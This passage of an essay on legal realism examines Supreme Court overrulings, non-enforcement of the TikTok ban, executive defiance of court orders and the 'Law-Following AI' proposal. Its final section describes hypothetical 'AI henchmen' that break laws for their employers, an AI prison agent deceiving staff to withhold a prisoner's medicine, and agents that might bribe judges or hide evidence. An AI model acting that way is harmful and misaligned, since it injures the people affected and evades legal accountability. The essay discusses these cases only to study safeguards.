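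*Booth* prohibited prosecutors from telling a jury considering a death sentence how the murder had affected the victim's family. The majority thought this had little to do with how blameworthy the murderer was. In 1989 Justice Byron White, who had dissented in *Booth*, voted to apply it to another case because the Court had not overruled it. Two years later the Court decided *Payne*, in which a grandmother had told a Tennessee jury how a small boy, who had survived the attack, cried for his murdered mother. This time White voted to overrule *Booth*, as did its three other dissenters and the two justices who had joined the Court since.

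Chief Justice William Rehnquist defended overruling *Booth* on the grounds that it had been decided by one vote over spirited dissents, that lower courts had applied it inconsistently, and that people don't rely on rules of evidence the way they rely on property and contract rules. Justice Thurgood Marshall answered that neither the law nor the facts behind *Booth* had changed in four years: "Only the personnel of this Court did." He warned that state officials would now defy any precedent decided by a single vote, hoping that a new majority would side with them.

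In *Casey*, Justices Sandra Day O'Connor, Anthony Kennedy and David Souter supplied the votes to keep the core of *Roe*, the right to an abortion before the fetus can survive outside the womb, though Republican presidents who opposed *Roe* had appointed all three. In June 2020 Mississippi asked the Supreme Court to review the state's ban on most abortions after fifteen weeks, and said that the case did not require the justices to overturn *Roe*. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg died that September, and Amy Coney Barrett replaced her. In its main brief, filed in 2021, Mississippi asked the Court to overrule both *Roe* and *Casey*.

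Five justices agreed. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a right to abortion had no deep roots in American history, that *Roe* was "egregiously wrong", and that lower courts had struggled to apply *Casey*. He also rejected the argument from reliance, reasoning that abortion is generally "unplanned activity" and that courts are poorly placed to judge broader claims about how women depended on the right. Roberts would have upheld Mississippi's law without overruling *Roe*. Justices Stephen Breyer, Sonia Sotomayor and Kagan wrote in a joint dissent that the Court had reversed itself only "because the composition of this Court has changed". They argued that two generations of women had made decisions about education, work and relationships knowing that they could end a pregnancy, and that the justices in *Casey* had already considered and rejected the case for overruling *Roe*.

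If either Kennedy or Ginsburg had still been on the Court and voted as before, there would have been only four votes to overrule Roe v. Wade. Mississippi's lawyers seem to have counted the votes the same way.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Federal Trade Commission polices unfair business practices. Under a 1914 law, a president may remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor*, and Congress later created dozens of agencies whose heads had similar protection. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, because keeping her was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A trial judge ruled for her, because lower courts have to follow the Supreme Court's precedents even when they expect the justices to abandon them.

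On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled for Trump. Roberts argued that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it on his behalf. He then wrote that every factor favored overruling *Humphrey's Executor*. Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, went through the same factors and found that each favored keeping it.

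| | Roberts, for the majority | Sotomayor, dissenting |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with other cases | Later rulings had all but limited the precedent to its facts | *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) had broadened it |
| Workability | Lower-court judges and Slaughter's own lawyers had between them read it in five different ways | Congress had applied it for ninety years; the recent confusion came from the Court's own emergency orders |
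| Reliance | Congress cannot rely on a ruling that gave it power belonging to the president | Congress, companies and the public all built on it |

Sotomayor has the stronger argument on reliance. Within weeks of the 1935 ruling, the House amended a labor bill to include the protection the Court had just approved. Roberts dismissed such reliance on the ground that the ruling had given Congress power it should not have had. But *stare decisis* matters only when a later court thinks a ruling was wrong, so reliance could never save a precedent if the mistake itself made the reliance illegitimate.

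The argument from consistency has a similar weakness, because a majority that dislikes a precedent can narrow it for years and then cite the narrowing as a reason to overrule it. Roberts had also written the 2010 and 2020 opinions that refused to extend *Humphrey's Executor*.

Party alone does not explain what changed between 1935 and 2026. In *Morrison*, seven of eight justices upheld job protection for a prosecutor who investigated the executive branch, and Rehnquist, a staunch conservative, wrote the opinion. Roberts later replaced Rehnquist, and Alito replaced O'Connor, who had also been in the majority. Republican presidents chose all four, but Roberts and Alito brought a different conservative view of the presidency. Chemerinsky (2026), in *A President Unbound*, notes that they were among the young lawyers in the Reagan administration who developed the theory of presidential power that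 the Court has now adopted.

No member of the earlier majority changed position in any of the four reversals. That means little for *Dobbs* and *Slaughter*, because nobody from the original majority was still on the Court. It means more for the Legal Tender Cases and *Payne*, which came so soon after the original rulings that little besides the membership had changed. Without the new justices, the old rulings would probably have survived.

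### Overruling without saying so

*Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) is harder to classify, because the majority denies that it overruled anything. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act forbids electoral practices that give voters of one race less opportunity than others to elect the candidates they prefer. Congress amended it in 1982 so that voters would not have to prove intent to discriminate. Under the test in *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), states sometimes had to draw districts in which a racial minority formed the majority. In *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), the Court voted 5–4 to apply that test to Alabama, with Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joining the three liberals.

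Three years later Roberts and Kavanaugh joined Alito's opinion for a 6–3 Court in *Callais*. Alito wrote that the Court was only updating the *Gingles* test. Voters who challenge a map must now offer an alternative map drawn without using race that still meets all the state's lawful goals, such as protecting its party's incumbents. They must also show that party loyalty does not explain why black and white residents vote differently. Their evidence as a whole must support a strong inference that the state discriminated on purpose.

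Alito said that this left *Allen* standing, because Alabama had not defended its map on partisan grounds. This is Llewellyn's strict view of precedent, which limits a case to the dispute the parties brought. Kagan replied that the Court in *Allen* had said that Section 2 depends on discriminatory effects, not intent. Her description seems more accurate. Under *Allen*, voters could have won by proving that a map left them with no chance of electing anyone, even if they couldn't prove why the state drew it. Now they will probably lose.

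*Callais* still doesn't belong with the four reversals, because the same nine justices decided it and *Allen*. A new appointment therefore can't explain why the two cases came out differently. Kavanaugh had also written in *Allen* that states' authority to draw districts by race might not last indefinitely, which gave some warning of his later vote. New appointments could explain a difference between *Callais* and *Gingles*, because every member of the 1986 Court had left by 2026.

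Steve Vladeck objects to rulings like this partly because the public may not notice them. He says it is harder for anyone to argue for a response when only lawyers understand what remains of a precedent (quoted in Fritze, *The Supreme Court keeps overturning precedent. It swears that it’s not*).

### How often precedents fall

The Supreme Court rarely overrules itself. Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* reports that 236 of the Court's 29,202 rulings through the 2024 term, or 0.8%, overturned an earlier one. From the 2005 term through the 2024 term, 21 of 1,471 did, or 1.4%. The overturned decisions had stood for about 29 years on average, though 71 had lasted ten years or less.

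The law professor Jonathan Adler wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Still the Stare Decisis Court (At Least For Now)* (2025) that the rate at which the Court overrules precedents had not risen under the six-justice conservative majority. A 2024 study described by Wake Up To Politics found that the Court had overruled an average of 1.6 precedents a term under Roberts, 2.4 under Rehnquist and 3.4 under Warren Burger. But the Court now hears far fewer cases. Howe gives the average number of majority opinions a term as 65.6, 94.8 and 131.5 respectively, so the Court overruled about 2.4 precedents per 100 opinions under Roberts, 2.5 under Rehnquist and 2.6 under Burger, which is hardly a difference. It overruled an average of 2.2 precedents a term from 2017 to 2024, and two in the 2025–26 term.

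Counting overrulings as a percentage of all rulings also makes precedent look safer than it is, because in most cases nobody asks the Court to overrule anything. Lee Epstein, whose data Fritze reports, studied 558 cases from 2005 to 2013 in which lawyers challenged an earlier decision. The Court explicitly overruled the decision in 4% of those cases but departed from it in about 28%. Lawyers presumably choose vulnerable precedents to challenge, so these figures don't show how likely the Court is to depart from an ordinary precedent. But they suggest that counting only explicit overrulings misses most departures from precedent.

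### Which precedents fall

In *Explaining the Overruling of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent* (2001), James Spriggs and Thomas Hansford tracked which decisions from the 1946 through 1995 terms the Court later overruled. The further the Court had moved ideologically from a precedent, the more likely that precedent was to be overruled, as one would expect if new members bring new preferences. Legal considerations also mattered. The Court was less likely to overrule its readings of statutes, as the doctrine of precedent recommends, and more likely to overrule decisions it had already criticized or limited. The political views of Congress and the president made no detectable difference.

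The finding about earlier criticism is ambiguous, as *Slaughter* shows. Justices may overrule a weakened precedent because the law has moved away from it, or the same justices may have weakened it because they wanted to overrule it.

Justices who dissent from a ruling seldom vote to follow it later. Spaeth and Segal looked for votes like White's in 1989 and Roberts's in *June Medical*, and found that dissenters cast them about 12% of the time. Justice Clarence Thomas is closer to the usual pattern. In 2001 he dissented when the Court voted 5–4 to uphold limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. On June 30, 2026, when he was the only justice left from the 2001 Court, it overruled that decision 6–3 in *NRSC v. FEC*. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) writes that his dissent formed the foundation of the majority's reasoning.

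If dissenters rarely drop their opposition, a precedent that passed by one vote becomes vulnerable when any justice who supported it leaves the Court. Recent overrulings may be just as vulnerable. Spriggs told Law360 that about 71% of overrulings under Chief Justice Roberts had been 5–4, compared with about 31% under Rehnquist.

Liberal justices do not defer to every precedent either. Alito complained in *Callais* that Kagan appealed to *stare decisis* while attacking three of the Court's other recent election rulings, and wrote that respect for precedent "cannot be a one-way street". But in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), when the Court overruled precedent and held that states need a unanimous jury to convict someone of a serious crime, Kagan joined Alito and Roberts in dissent. SCOTUSblog attributes her vote to a wish to uphold precedent. Ginsburg, Breyer and Sotomayor voted to overrule with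 Thomas, Kavanaugh and Justice Neil Gorsuch, so the vote did not split along ideological lines.

### In defense of the new majority

The judges who made an error are the least likely to see it, because they have already heard the opposing arguments and rejected them. We should therefore expect corrections to follow changes in the Court's membership even if every judge is sincerely trying to get the law right. Justice Antonin Scalia made a related point against Marshall in *Payne*, saying that it would be a victory for power over reason to keep a badly supported ruling only because "it once attracted five votes".

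*Brown v. Board of Education* is the standard example of an overruling that followed a change of judges. None of the justices who had approved segregation in 1896 were still on the Court in 1954, and Earl Warren had replaced Fred Vinson as chief justice after the case was first argued. Defenders of *Dobbs* ask whether the Court should have kept segregation if the same challenge had come in 1897, with nothing different except a few judges. Most people would say no, so a change of judges cannot be enough to condemn an overruling.

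But *Brown* was unanimous, so it did not depend on one new vote. The joint dissenters in *Dobbs* argued that the country had learned much about segregation since 1896, while nothing comparable had happened to undermine *Roe*. And judges can change their minds without being replaced, as one justice did in 1937 when he cast the deciding vote to uphold a minimum wage law.

The argument from fresh eyes is a reason not to accuse new justices of bad faith, but it doesn't show that they are right, since the next majority can use the same argument to overrule their decisions. A better sign that a justice takes precedent seriously is that she sometimes follows rulings she would like to overrule, even when she has the votes to do so.

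Another defense is democratic. Voters elect the presidents who nominate justices and the senators who confirm them, so a Court that never changed course would leave the public under the control of judges chosen by earlier generations. This argument has some force, especially for constitutional rulings that no legislature can undo. But elections change the Court erratically. Jimmy Carter appointed no justices in his four years as president, while Donald Trump appointed three in his first four. Justices also never cite an election as a reason for overruling a precedent. A justice who defends *Dobbs* or *Slaughter* as the voters' choice has largely accepted the realist's explanation of the ruling, since the reason given in her opinion is that the Constitution had meant the same thing all along.

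### Appointees who disappoint

Presidents also can't be sure how their appointees will vote. Abraham Lincoln reportedly chose Chase partly because he expected him to uphold the paper money, but Chase voted against it. CAFE, a publisher of legal podcasts and newsletters, lists several rulings from the 2025–26 term in which Trump's appointees helped defeat him. Gorsuch and Barrett voted against his emergency tariffs. Kavanaugh and Barrett joined Roberts and the three liberals in rejecting his attempt to restrict birthright citizenship, which the Court had recognized since 1898.

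On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court ruled 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* that Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, was entitled to notice and a chance to respond before Trump could fire her. Roberts and Kavanaugh joined the liberals. According to the ABA Journal, Thomas and Barrett thought the majority was wrong on the substance, while Alito and Gorsuch thought it had taken up the case too early. The two rulings do not directly conflict, because Roberts left open in *Slaughter* whether the central bank's history sets it apart from other agencies.

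These votes are good evidence that the justices are not simply loyal to the president who chose them, but weaker evidence that precedent is safe from new appointments. Conservative lawyers had criticized *Roe* and *Humphrey's Executor* for decades before Trump took office, and he could find nominees who shared those views without knowing how they would vote on tariffs. All three of his appointees voted to overrule both precedents.

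## What if officials do not enforce the law as written?

Courts depend on executive branch officials to carry out their rulings. A judge can order a fine or a prisoner's release, but these officials collect the money and unlock the cell. They often decide whether a violation comes to court at all, too. Llewellyn included them, along with judges, when he identified law with what officials do about disputes. On that view, a statute that officials decline to enforce stops being law, even if the Supreme Court has just upheld it.

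### Choosing which violations to pursue

Enforcement discretion is an official's power to choose which violations of law to pursue. The usual justification is that resources are limited. A police officer who stops one speeding driver has to let others pass, and a prosecutor with time for 50 trials cannot hold 500. In *Ensuring Lawful Governance* (2025), the White House cited "limited enforcement resources" when it told agencies to concentrate on regulations that statutes squarely authorize. But that order selects regulations by whether the president considers them lawful, not by whether the government has the resources to enforce them.

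The Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), the Supreme Court held that this duty does not give the president the power to forbid the execution of laws. Congress had told the postmaster general to pay some mail contractors, and the Court held that he had to comply.

Ordinary inaction is much harder to challenge. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing lethal injection wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had never approved for executions. The Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to act, partly because the agency knows best how to use its staff and money. The Court did not decide whether judges could intervene if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it abandoned its duties. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the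 Court held that two states could not sue over guidelines that limited immigration arrests, and again left extreme cases undecided. A president might therefore breach his duty to execute a statute without anyone being able to sue.

### The TikTok ban

In 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. Starting January 19, 2025, the Act barred companies in the United States from distributing, maintaining or updating the video app TikTok unless the app's American operation was free of Chinese control. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a free speech challenge to the Act two days before the deadline.

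A company that breaks the Act faces a penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user who gets or updates the app as a result. Matt Schettenhelm, an analyst quoted by Mobile World Live, multiplied the maximum penalty by TikTok's 170 million American users and got $850 billion. The Act makes the attorney general responsible for enforcing it, and under the U.S. Code the attorney general "shall conduct investigations" of possible violations.

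President Joe Biden had one day left in office when the ban began, and Price and Jalonick (2025) reported that he would leave enforcement to his successor. On January 20, President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the Act for 75 days. The Act let a president postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced, but Trump did not certify this.

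Oracle and Akamai soon resumed providing technical services to TikTok, but Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores. The Justice Department wrote to Apple and Google on January 30, and both wrote back. Attorney General Pamela Bondi replied on February 11 with letters, *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), in which she promised to take no action and said that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" over conduct through April 5. Apple and Google began restoring TikTok on February 13, according to The Desk (2025).

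When Trump extended the pause in April, Bondi went further and told companies in letters from the Justice Department that month that they had "committed no violation of the Act" and had incurred no liability. She reasoned that the Act, properly read, does not infringe the president's core powers over national security and foreign affairs. Lawfare, a legal news site, lists ten companies that received letters from the department.

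The journalist Charlie Savage compares the letters with the Obama administration's policy of "deferred action" for some immigrants. That administration said it could revoke the deferral, and it did not claim that deferral made anyone's presence lawful. Bondi, by contrast, claimed that the companies were not breaking the law, and she meant to bind later administrations.

Her reading is hard to reconcile with the statute. The Act names TikTok, sets a date and allows a single limited postponement, which would be pointless if the president could suspend the ban whenever he thought foreign policy required it. But the Supreme Court had not rejected her argument, because TikTok had challenged the Act on free speech grounds, not as an intrusion on the president's powers.

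Trump kept extending the pause until January 2026, when TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, handed control of the American business to a joint venture. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the Act can treat a company as foreign-controlled. According to the Justice Department's page on *Foreign Adversary Apps*, the president determines whether a sale meets the Act's conditions, and Trump had approved this one in September 2025. Alan Rozenshtein (2025), in *The TikTok Ban Withers Away*, had warned that non-enforcement might permanently nullify the law. Congress did get a sale, but it came a year late and only the president had to approve its terms.

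### A bad man, a citizen and a lawyer

Holmes's bad man asks what a court would do if the case came before it. After January 17, 2025, a court would probably have imposed the penalty, so he would have kept TikTok out of his app store. If he also considered what prosecutors would do, he would have put it back on January 20, because only the attorney general could sue and the president had told her not to. Luban's complaint that Holmes left the inspector out of his theory matters here because considering enforcement reverses the bad man's decision.

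A conscientious person wants to do what the law requires. The Act penalizes companies that provide services to TikTok, so ordinary users had nothing to decide. But suppose a manager at a hosting company had to decide whether to keep TikTok's servers running. She would read the Act, see that it plainly covered her company, and note that the Supreme Court had upheld it. She should take Bondi's letter seriously as a legal opinion from the responsible official. If she found its reasoning as weak as it looks, she would stop providing the service even though nobody would punish her for continuing.

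A cautious company lawyer also considers the risk of punishment after Trump leaves office. Good Morning America pointed out that the government has five years to bring a case, while Trump's term ends in January 2029. A new attorney general could sue over the first violations until January 2030, and over the last ones until January 2031. If an app store served 50 million users, the maximum penalty would be $250 billion. Even a 1% chance of paying that is an expected loss of $2.5 billion, probably more than the store would earn from TikTok in a year.

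The lawyer would therefore want a written release, and would then worry about whether it was legally effective. Bondi based the releases on her authority to settle cases, but a settlement normally ends a dispute about past conduct. Her February letters covered nearly two months still to come, so they worked more like a license to break the Act. The wording also varied. The April letters to Apple and Google gave up the government's claims, while those to Amazon and Microsoft only denied that there had been a violation.

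Courts sometimes protect people who relied on an official's assurance. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), the Supreme Court threw out a conviction for demonstrating near a courthouse because the police had told the demonstrators they could stand there. But that was a criminal case, and the demonstrators had good reason to trust the police about what counted as "near". Apple's lawyers, by contrast, had a clear statute and a unanimous ruling. heise online's *TikTok ban in the USA* reports Rozenshtein's warning that promises not to enforce a law often fail in court. The lawyer might still advise the company to go ahead, as Apple's and Google's presumably did, but only because she judged the remaining risk to be small.

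### Who interprets the law for the executive

Bondi's letters gave companies an interpretation of the law. Officials need interpretations too, and most come from inside the executive branch. The Office of Legal Counsel, a small group of lawyers in the Justice Department, answers legal questions from the president and the agencies. Agencies treat its written opinions as binding unless the attorney general or the president overrules them. Many of these questions never reach a court because nobody affected can sue, so the office's answer is often final. In 2002 it advised that harsh interrogation methods the Central Intelligence Agency wanted to use were not torture under federal criminal law. The office withdrew its main opinion two years later, but in 2009 the attorney general promised not to prosecute interrogators who had followed its advice in good faith.

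In February 2025, Trump made this arrangement stricter with Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*. Section 7 requires federal employees to treat the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general as "controlling" in their official work (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025). Employees may not present a contrary reading as the government's position unless the president or the attorney general permits it. The government would presumably give the same instruction to any AI agent that did an employee's work.

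The case for the order starts from the Constitution, which gives the executive power to the president and charges him with executing the laws. He needs subordinates to do this, and according to the order's preamble in the Federal Register (2025), officials with vast power "must be supervised and controlled by the people's elected President". If each agency followed its own reading of the law, the government could argue opposite positions in two courts, and voters would not know whom to blame. Section 7 also leaves judges free to reject the president's reading. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court later accepted much of the argument about presidential control.

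Critics can reply that a president has no power to amend a statute by misreading it, and that federal employees swear to support the Constitution, not his opinion of it. Employees who disagree with a bad reading are also a check on it, often before it harms anyone. Under section 7, a president who wants to do something a statute forbids can declare that the statute permits it, and every official then has to work on that basis. The defenders are right that someone has to settle disagreements within the executive. But their reliance on the courts works best when officials act against someone who can sue, and much less well when officials do nothing, as with TikTok.

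A dispute over immigration detention shows that the executive's reading of a law can matter even when people sue. The administration read the immigration statute as allowing it to hold many immigrants without a chance of release on bond. Reason (2026) cites a Politico analysis which found that 347 judges had rejected the administration's arguments in more than 2,400 cases, while 20 had accepted them. The administration kept applying its reading to new detainees. It was entitled to keep defending that reading in court, because a trial judge's ruling generally binds the government only in that case, and a higher court might have disagreed with all 347 judges. But detainees who never filed a case remained in detention solely because of the executive's reading.

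### When officials disobey a court

Continuing to argue for a reading of the law that courts have rejected is different from disobeying an order in a particular case. *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026) describes an Associated Press review of court records from the Trump administration's first 15 months. District judges had ruled that the administration was violating an order in at least 31 lawsuits, about one in eight of those in which courts had at least temporarily blocked its actions. The lawsuits concerned layoffs, spending cuts, deportations and other policies. Legal scholars and former judges could remember at most a few violations over the full four-year terms of other recent administrations.

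Most of the known violations are in habeas corpus cases, in which a prisoner asks a court to decide whether the government is holding him lawfully. Pompilio and Wittes (2026), in *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders*, collected immigration cases from press reports, lists compiled by judges and the government, and a computer search of court dockets. They checked that a judge had found a violation in each. A case can appear in several rows of the table.

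| What officials did despite a court order | Cases |
|---|---|
| Failed to file a document, or filed it late | 143 |
| Failed to release the detainee on time | 110 |
| Released the detainee with conditions the order did not allow | 50 |
| Moved the detainee out of the district | 49 |
| Kept the detainee's property | 49 |
| Failed to bring the detainee back to the district | 36 |
| Failed to produce evidence | 33 |
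| Failed to hold a bond hearing | 30 |
| Deported the detainee | 8 |

Some of these violations were trivial, such as a report that arrived a day late. In almost every case, judges eventually got the government to comply, usually by threatening contempt, but they rarely punished anyone. Nearly two-thirds of the cases came from Minnesota, where the government had sent 3,000 immigration agents. Judges and reporters also looked harder for violations there, so the violations may actually be spread more evenly across the country.

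The counts have risen since. *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 740 such habeas cases by June 2026, along with 34 other lawsuits. Immigrants had filed 83,328 habeas cases by late September, according to *Tracking the Historic Rise of Habeas Cases Filed by Detained Immigrants* (Talbot, Rebala and Astudillo, 2026), so the known violations affect roughly one case in a hundred. The real share is probably higher, because nobody has checked every docket, and some judges learned of violations only when the government admitted them in another case.

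In Minnesota the government disputed the count of violations. On January 28, 2026, Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz issued an order listing 96 court orders that immigration officials had violated in 74 cases. Daniel Rosen, the chief federal prosecutor there, had the first dozen cases on the list checked and told Schiltz that his order was "far beyond the pale of accuracy". These cases were not a random sample, and one was a duplicate, but Rosen conceded in his summary that there had been a violation or a late release in at least four of the other eleven. The judges then rechecked every case. In *Juan T.R. v. Noem* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), Schiltz reported mistakes in both directions and a corrected total of 97 orders in 66 cases. He added 113 more violated orders from 77 other cases.

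Schiltz blamed much of this on the government sending so many agents without enough lawyers for the lawsuits that were sure to follow. Many of the habeas violations may therefore come from overload rather than a decision to disobey. That explanation works less well for some of the policy cases. After a judge stopped Homeland Security from making disaster relief depend on states' cooperation with immigration enforcement, officials kept the condition in some grants and said it would apply if a higher court overturned his ruling. The judge, a George W. Bush appointee, found that this violated his order.

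The White House told the Associated Press that the administration would "continue to comply with lawful court rulings". Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, said that officials were "generally complying, appealing and winning". He has a point about winning, since in 15 of the 31 lawsuits a higher court allowed the policy, limited what the trial judge could do about the violation, or both. Democratic presidents had appointed 22 of the judges who found violations and Republican presidents 7, but this means little without knowing which judges heard the other lawsuits. *Trump-appointed judge again holds admin in contempt over deportation* (Lotz, September 2026) reported a contempt ruling from one of Trump's appointees.

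Winning on appeal doesn't excuse earlier disobedience, however. American law generally requires people to obey even a mistaken court order until a court lifts it. Hart's players must likewise play on with the score the scorer gives them. An official who obeys only the rulings he considers lawful has taken over the scorer's job. Justice Sotomayor warned in 2025 that the Supreme Court encourages such disobedience when it "rewards noncompliance" by granting the government's requests anyway.

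### Law that nobody is enforcing

For a year, the officials responsible for the TikTok ban did nothing to enforce it. If law is what officials do, the ban was not law that year, but companies still responded to it. Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores for more than three weeks and restored it only after receiving written releases, and ByteDance eventually gave up control of a valuable business. Bondi also wrote about what the Act meant and who had violated it, as though it was still law.

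A realist can answer that the companies feared what later officials would do, so the law was a prediction of what officials would do over the next five years. This explains Apple's caution, but it doesn't explain how a new attorney general could sue Google in 2029 over downloads in March 2025. She would have to prove that Google broke the law in March 2025. If the law then was whatever officials were doing, Google broke no law and she has no case. Her suit makes sense only if the Act prohibited the downloads while nobody was enforcing it.

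The realist could say instead that the law in March 2025 was whatever officials eventually do about conduct in that month. Then nobody could know what the law was until the deadline for suing had passed, and a lawyer who wanted to state it would have to predict the 2028 election. Such a prediction may be good advice about risk, but it is an odd account of what the Act required.

Long neglect can still weaken a law. If officials, courts and the public all ignore a rule for generations, it becomes hard to say in what sense it is still their law. But American courts seldom treat a statute as repealed just because nobody has used it, and officials sometimes revive old laws. Arizona banned nearly all abortions in 1864, and for almost fifty years *Roe v. Wade* kept prosecutors from using the ban. In April 2024, after *Dobbs* had overturned *Roe*, the state's highest court ruled that prosecutors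 could enforce the ban again. The legislature voted to repeal it within weeks, which would have been unnecessary if decades without prosecutions had already repealed it.

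## Should a law-following AI forecast courts or interpret the law itself?

A president who wants to ignore a statute or a court order needs officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. If AI agents take over the officials' work, whether the agents refuse will depend on how developers designed them. An AI agent is a system that can carry out long tasks on a computer, such as deciding claims or moving money, with little supervision. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), propose agents that refuse to follow illegal orders or to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones.

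A law-following AI has to work out which orders are illegal. When the legal sources leave that open, it could use a predictive standard and treat an order as lawful if it forecasts that a court would hold the order lawful. Or it could use an interpretive standard and treat an order as lawful if the best reading of the sources permits it.

### Henchmen and law-followers

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their employer and treat the law only as a source of risk. A henchman usually obeys the law to avoid trouble, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but breaks it whenever its employer stands to gain more than he risks. It reasons like Holmes's bad man, but on someone else's behalf. In some ways a henchman is more dangerous than a human accomplice, because it has no interests of its own that prosecutors could appeal to with a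 plea bargain, and its owner may be able to erase its memory.

The proposal is mainly about governments. In one of the article's examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a disrespectful prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. Under current American law, the prisoner can sue the warden for damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue. The agent is not a "person" under the relevant statute, the state may be immune, and the agent deceived the staff who withheld the medicine. An agent also doesn't fear prison or lawsuits. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want governments to test agents for lawfulness before giving them sensitive jobs. They are less sure what to require of private users.

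They want agents to take something like Hart's internal point of view. People disagree about whether an AI system can have attitudes, but the article's proposal requires only that an agent behave like someone who accepts the rules. Even so, an agent can accept a rule and still not know what it requires when the rule is unclear.

O'Keefe and colleagues don't want perfect obedience either. They care much more that an agent obeys the Constitution and laws against murder than that it obeys jaywalking laws. They would also let it take some legal risks, partly because law develops when people test its limits. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) add that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Legislators may also have written some rules expecting officials to enforce them only occasionally.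 An agent that always obeyed those rules would remove the discretion that made them tolerable.

### The law or the developer's values

Developers already train their models to refuse some requests on ethical grounds. In early 2024, Google's Gemini drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and refused to draw a white couple, although it would draw couples of other races. Many people concluded that Google had built its employees' politics into the product. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law is a more legitimate source of limits, because elected legislatures enact it and a few companies' staff do not represent the public. Unlike ethics, the law also has sources that people largely agree on and courts that can settle disputes about what it means.

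This is a strong argument where the law is clear. An agent that refuses to help murder its employer's rival applies a rule that almost everyone accepts and that no developer invented. The argument is weaker where the law is unclear, because the advantage there is that courts can settle the question. If the realists are right about such cases, the answer may depend on who the judges are, and the agent would get its limits from those judges rather than a legislature.

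The argument also assumes a reasonably democratic government. A dictatorship could use law-following agents to report dissidents, as its laws might require. The preprint of *Law-Following AI* lists this as an open question and warns that such agents may promote "rule by law" in an autocracy. The published version leaves this question off its list.

### Forecasting a court

O'Keefe and colleagues find the predictive standard intuitively appealing. An agent that relied on its own legal reasoning might reach "radically unorthodox" conclusions, and acting on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. It might also conclude that the law gives no answer. An agent that forecasts rulings instead defers to human courts, which most people already accept as the authority on disputed law.

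They acknowledge that philosophers have criticized the prediction theory, but point out that forecasting can be a sensible way to act under uncertainty even if law is not a prediction. This seems right. Hart's best objection was that a judge cannot find the law by predicting her own decision, but an AI agent would be predicting someone else's. Anyone can also check the agent's forecasts against later rulings to see how often it was wrong.

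The standard helps less with questions that courts never decide, including many about what the executive branch may do. Suppose the Justice Department had told an agent to write the letters assuring companies that they could ignore the TikTok ban. The agent could not easily forecast a ruling on whether the president had the power to suspend the ban, because a court might never hear the question. It could ask how a court would rule if it did hear the question, but with few similar rulings to learn from, it would have to rely mostly on its own interpretation of the law.

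An agent might also be able to influence the outcome it is forecasting. Its employer is less likely to lose in court if the agent bribes a judge, commits perjury, hides evidence or persuades the president to grant a pardon. None of these methods makes the original act lawful, so O'Keefe and colleagues would not let the agent include them in its forecast. The agent would also have to assume that the court knows what happened. Otherwise, the uncertainty about facts that Frank described would make any act without witnesses count as probably lawful.

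O'Keefe and colleagues suggest modeling an AI agent's forecasts on the "Erie guess", named after *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938). A federal court that hears a dispute between citizens of different states often has to apply state law. If the state's own rulings are inconclusive, the federal judge estimates how the state's highest court would decide. In an example they take from the law professor Stephen Sachs, the judge may not base her estimate on the deciding justice being easily bribed. O'Keefe and colleagues think an agent's forecasts need similar constraints.

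A justice who nearly always votes for employers is a harder case than bribery. If an agent may consider that voting record when it forecasts a ruling, its view of what is lawful will change with the judges. If it may not, it has to forecast an idealized court that decides only on legal grounds. That is almost the same as interpreting the law, and the forecast will be less accurate wherever real judges respond to something else.

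### Fit and justification

Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known account of how to find the best reading of the law when legal sources don't seem to settle a question. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he proposed that a judge first look for readings that fit, meaning that they account for most of what legislatures and courts have already decided. If several readings fit well enough, the judge should choose the one that gives those decisions the best moral justification.

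One of his examples was *McLoughlin v. O'Brian*, an English case about a woman whose husband and children were hurt in a road accident. She learned of it about two hours later and suffered severe shock when she saw them in the hospital. Earlier courts had awarded damages for shock to people who saw an accident or came upon it soon afterwards.

A judge could say that careless drivers have to pay only for physical injuries, but this fails the test of fit because courts had already made them pay for shock. She could say that drivers must pay for any shock they could have foreseen, or she could add an exception to that rule for damages that would ruin a driver who was only slightly careless. The last two readings both arguably fit the earlier cases, so she has to decide which is fairer.

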